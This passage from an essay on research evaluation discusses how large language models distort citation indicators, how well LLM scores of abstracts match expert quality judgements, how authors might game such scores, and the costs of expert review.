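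The third premise fails for effects that a whole field shares, because field normalisation removes a general rise in citations without anyone having to know which ones came from an LLM. Defenders of indicators also argue that the counts were always noisy, with gift authors and unread references, and that evenly spread errors cancel out in a ranking. The arithmetic is correct, though additional random noise does some harm, gradually. If a citation indicator correlates with quality at 0.40 and LLMs add random variance equal to a quarter of the indicator's existing variance, the correlation falls to 0.36 (0.40 ÷ √1.25).

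The reply holds only if the errors are even or random, and LLM errors are often neither. LLM use differs widely between countries, and models that suggest references from memory favour famous papers. Nobody can correct for such differences within a field without measuring them. The argument doesn't show that comparisons of whole fields or countries have become meaningless. It is stronger against using the indicators to judge individuals, for which they were already weak evidence.

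### Repairing the indicators

Some bibliometricians would keep the indicators and clean up the data behind them. The table lists four repairs.

| Repair | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reference checks before publication | Invented references | Real works that a model chose |
| Baselines from before 2023 | General growth that looks like improvement | Researchers with no earlier record |
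| Dated database snapshots | Figures that nobody can reproduce | Errors already in the snapshot |
| Separate figures for each index | Hidden differences in coverage | The choice of index |

If a department's output is 30% above its pre-2023 trend and similar departments are 25% above theirs, the department has gained only 4% on them (1.30 ÷ 1.25).

Some databases publish dated copies of their records, so anyone can repeat a citation count made from them. For example, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, used the May 2025 OpenAlex snapshot to count citations up to the end of 2024. Reporting separate figures for each index would help a doctor whose later case reports in Cureus are missing from the Web of Science, because an evaluator who saw both numbers would at least ask why they differ.

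The counting method belongs in the report too, because full and fractional counting can put the same researcher on opposite sides of the world average. A usable report would give:

- both scores, the number of papers and the citations to each;
- the database, the date of the snapshot and the last year of citations counted;
- the scheme that assigned the papers to fields;
- the same figures from a second index.

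These repairs make the records more accurate and the figures easier to check, but none of them catches a citation that an LLM chose and nobody thought about. Lepori and colleagues therefore call for researchers to recalibrate the standard methods. They suggest treating the sudden spread of LLMs as a natural experiment and comparing citation and co-authorship patterns before and after it.

### Scores from LLMs

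An LLM can also score papers directly. Usually, a program sends the model an article's title and abstract with the REF's scoring guidelines and asks for a score from 1* to 4*. Single scores are usually wrong because the model gives most articles about 3*, so researchers average the scores from repeated requests and use only the ranking. In Thelwall's first test, on 51 articles in library and information science, one round of scores correlated with his own at 0.20 and the average of 15 rounds at 0.51. Sending only titles and abstracts and averaging 30 rounds raised the correlation to 0.67.

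Oddly, the model evaluates papers better when given less of their text. Thelwall suspects that it relies mainly on what authors claim about their own work, and that the rest of the paper may confuse it.

Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, compared ChatGPT's scores for up to 200 articles in each of the REF's 34 fields with the average REF score of the submitting department. The correlation was 0.78 in psychology, 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine, where abstracts tend to report facts without saying why they matter. Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, made a much larger comparison and found that ChatGPT's scores agreed with departmental quality better than citation rates did in as many as 26 of the 34 fields.

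Departmental averages are a crude measure because the articles each department submits vary in quality. The averages are also public, so a model could have learned which departments score well, though tests suggest that it rarely recognises an article's department from the title and abstract. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues instead used scores that experts had given in departmental reviews, and also found a positive correlation.

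LLM scores also cover more research than citations do. A model can score an article on the day it appears, while the article needs two or three years to collect enough citations to count. Citations are close to useless as a guide to quality in the arts and humanities. They also directly reflect only scholarly influence, whereas an evaluator can ask a model about originality, rigour and value to society, although answers based on an abstract are only guesses.

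Wu and colleagues tested LLMs against a different kind of expert judgement, using the platform H1 Connect, where invited biomedical experts recommend articles they find noteworthy and rate them good, very good or exceptional. The models first had to distinguish 4,994 articles that at least three experts had recommended from 4,538 articles in the same journal issues that no expert had recommended. GPT-4o-mini, after training on about 7,600 labelled examples, classified 84% of the test articles correctly. GPT-5 without such training classified 69% to 72% correctly. Labelling every article as recommended would have been correct for 53%. When the models had to predict the ratings of recommended articles, the best accuracy was 46%, compared with 33% for guessing.

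Citations did about as well as the best model on the first task. Expert recommendations correlated with normalised citations at 0.63 or more. On the measure used, 0.63 means that a random recommended article has more citations than a random unrecommended one about 82% of the time. But the citations had taken at least four years to accumulate, and the recommendations may have attracted some of them. The models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, although an abstract still contains little evidence of rigour.

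Lepori and colleagues attribute this pattern to the difference between semantics, what words mean, and pragmatics, how a text relates to the situation in which somebody uses it. A model can identify from an abstract that a paper is about vitamin D, because that information is in the words. Whether the paper should earn its author a promotion depends on what the post requires, what was already known in the field and who else has applied, and none of that is in the abstract. They expect LLMs to be good at labelling topics and sorting papers into broad fields, less good at narrow specialties and inconsistent when judging one paper or person. In one study they review, ChatGPT could not reliably identify the prominent scholars at a single university.

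For tasks about meaning, they would have people check a sample of the model's output and correct it. They would leave decisions about individuals to people, with the model only assisting. They see more promise in scoring whole fields, where the average of many scores might approximate the collective opinion of researchers.

Nobody knows much about the biases of LLM scores. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined 99,277 REF articles and found that ChatGPT's scores were significantly higher for harder-to-read abstracts in 23 of the 34 fields. Experts' departmental scores showed the same pattern in nine fields. In engineering, the correlation with reading difficulty was 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.07 for the experts. Averaging scores by department would weaken the experts' correlation, but the gap also appeared among 3,000 health and life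 science articles with individual scores. Thelwall, an information scientist, assigned those individual scores himself.

LLM scores are also harder to inspect than citation counts. A researcher can look up who cited a paper, but could not work out why a model gave it 2.8 instead of 3.1, even with full access to the model's parameters. A model can write justifications for its scores, but Thelwall finds these too vague to help. The score may also change with the next version of the model, whereas a citation count rarely falls.

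Journals could also receive such scores. Thelwall and Kousha (2025), in *Journal quality factors from ChatGPT*, average the scores of a journal's articles and consider the result a plausible indicator in all fields, especially those like mathematics, where citations are a weak measure of quality. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) instead proposes measuring how much of a paper models can recall. Across 17 models and 549 computer science papers, this measure correlated with citations at only 0.15, and a small model outperformed most of the larger ones.

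Thelwall wrote in 2025 that there were too many unknowns to use LLM scores in any important context. In an interview with Urs (2025) in *LLMs, AI, and the Future of Research Evaluation*, he described a supporting role for them, for instance when two experts disagree about an article.

### How authors would respond to LLM scores

The correlations above come from abstracts whose authors had no reason to please a model. If a government used LLM scores for titles and abstracts to decide each university's funding, authors would have a reason. Any author could ask an LLM for ten versions of an abstract, have a model score each one repeatedly, and submit the version with the best score.

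If wording alone typically moves an article's average score by 0.1, the best of ten versions will score about 0.15 higher than the original. Most articles score close to 3, so even this small gain can change the ranking. If the averages typically differ by 0.2, an article from the middle of the ranking would move ahead of about 77% of the others with no change to the research.

These figures are invented, but experiments suggest that the method can work. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that automated rewriting with superficial edits raised the overall LLM review score of 36% of papers in some scenarios, though a default editing prompt had no significant effect. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which abstracts were repeatedly paraphrased using LLM review scores as a guide. It concludes that framing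 can affect the scores.

Once all authors rewrite their abstracts, the advantage disappears, but anyone who stops falls behind. The abstracts also become less informative. Thelwall expects authors to oversell their work, and journals to let them if LLM scores replace the impact factor. A model that relies on authors' claims can distinguish strong papers from weak ones only while weak papers contain weaker claims. LLMs already write or edit many abstracts, so making a claim stronger takes just one more prompt. Authors might gain without trying, since LLM editing tends to produce the complex prose that ChatGPT seems to score more highly.

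Authors may struggle to game the scores because they might not know which model the evaluators will use, models change several times a year, and referees may reject an exaggerated abstract. The evaluators could also keep the model secret, but Thelwall wants them to publish its name and version, the prompt, the settings and the random seed so that researchers can check their own scores. If they publish these before the deadline, authors can practise on the exact evaluator. Publishing them afterwards would prevent this for one round. A successful trial would still be a poor guide to later rounds, because its abstracts would have been written before anyone had a reason to game the scores.

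Gaming citations requires other documents, which leave a public trace that investigators can follow, whereas rewriting an abstract before publication leaves no such trace.

### Relying less on numbers

Several reform initiatives aim to reduce evaluators' reliance on indicators. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) opposes judging research by the journal it appeared in. Under the ten principles of the 2015 Leiden Manifesto, evaluators should use numbers only to support expert judgement and should assess individuals by reading their work. The 2022 agreement of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) cautions against inappropriate uses of the h-index and the impact factor. Thelwall finds that all ten Leiden principles also apply to the scores LLMs give research, and adds that evaluators should weigh the costs of each method and comply with copyright law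 when they give papers to a model.

Larivière opposes new AI indicators because the algorithms would absorb and strengthen the biases of current evaluation. He thinks more indicators and "a false sense of sophistication" in them are the last things research evaluation needs.

Expert reading doesn't depend on how easy papers are to produce or why authors cite them. A nutrition researcher who reads a sixth paper linking the same dietary score to kidney disease can see that it adds nothing, but the paper still raises a publication count by one. Experts can also credit work that produces no papers, such as software or public service.

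The main objection to expert review is the time and money it takes. For the 2021 REF, 1,120 experts assessed 185,594 outputs in a year. At least two experts assessed each output, so the average was more than 330 outputs per expert. The exercise cost £471 million, or about £7,000 per researcher. Thelwall considers this reasonable for an exercise that directs £15 billion, but too expensive for less important decisions. Experts also disagree with one another and have biases.

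LLMs are also affecting expert review. Rushforth and colleagues report that 21% of the 76,000 reviews at the 2026 ICLR conference were written entirely by AI. They expect reviewers in national exercises to use LLMs secretly if the organisers ban the tools. Panel scores would then come partly from LLMs, without the averaging or the published prompt.

Rushforth and colleagues conclude that the type of assessment matters most. They see the greatest danger where governments distribute money by counting publications, and a serious but different one in large peer review exercises such as the REF. The Dutch system looks safer to them because departments evaluate themselves in writing and discuss the evaluation face to face with a panel of experts. The result doesn't directly determine funding, so nobody gains much by cheating. But the system is safer partly because it leaves out the hardest decisions,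 about how to divide the money, which governments still have to make some other way.

A hiring committee could ask each shortlisted candidate to explain two or three of their papers in detail. Someone who did little of the work would find this difficult, whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The committee can't do this with all 250 applicants, though, so it will probably still use journal names and citation counts for the first cut.
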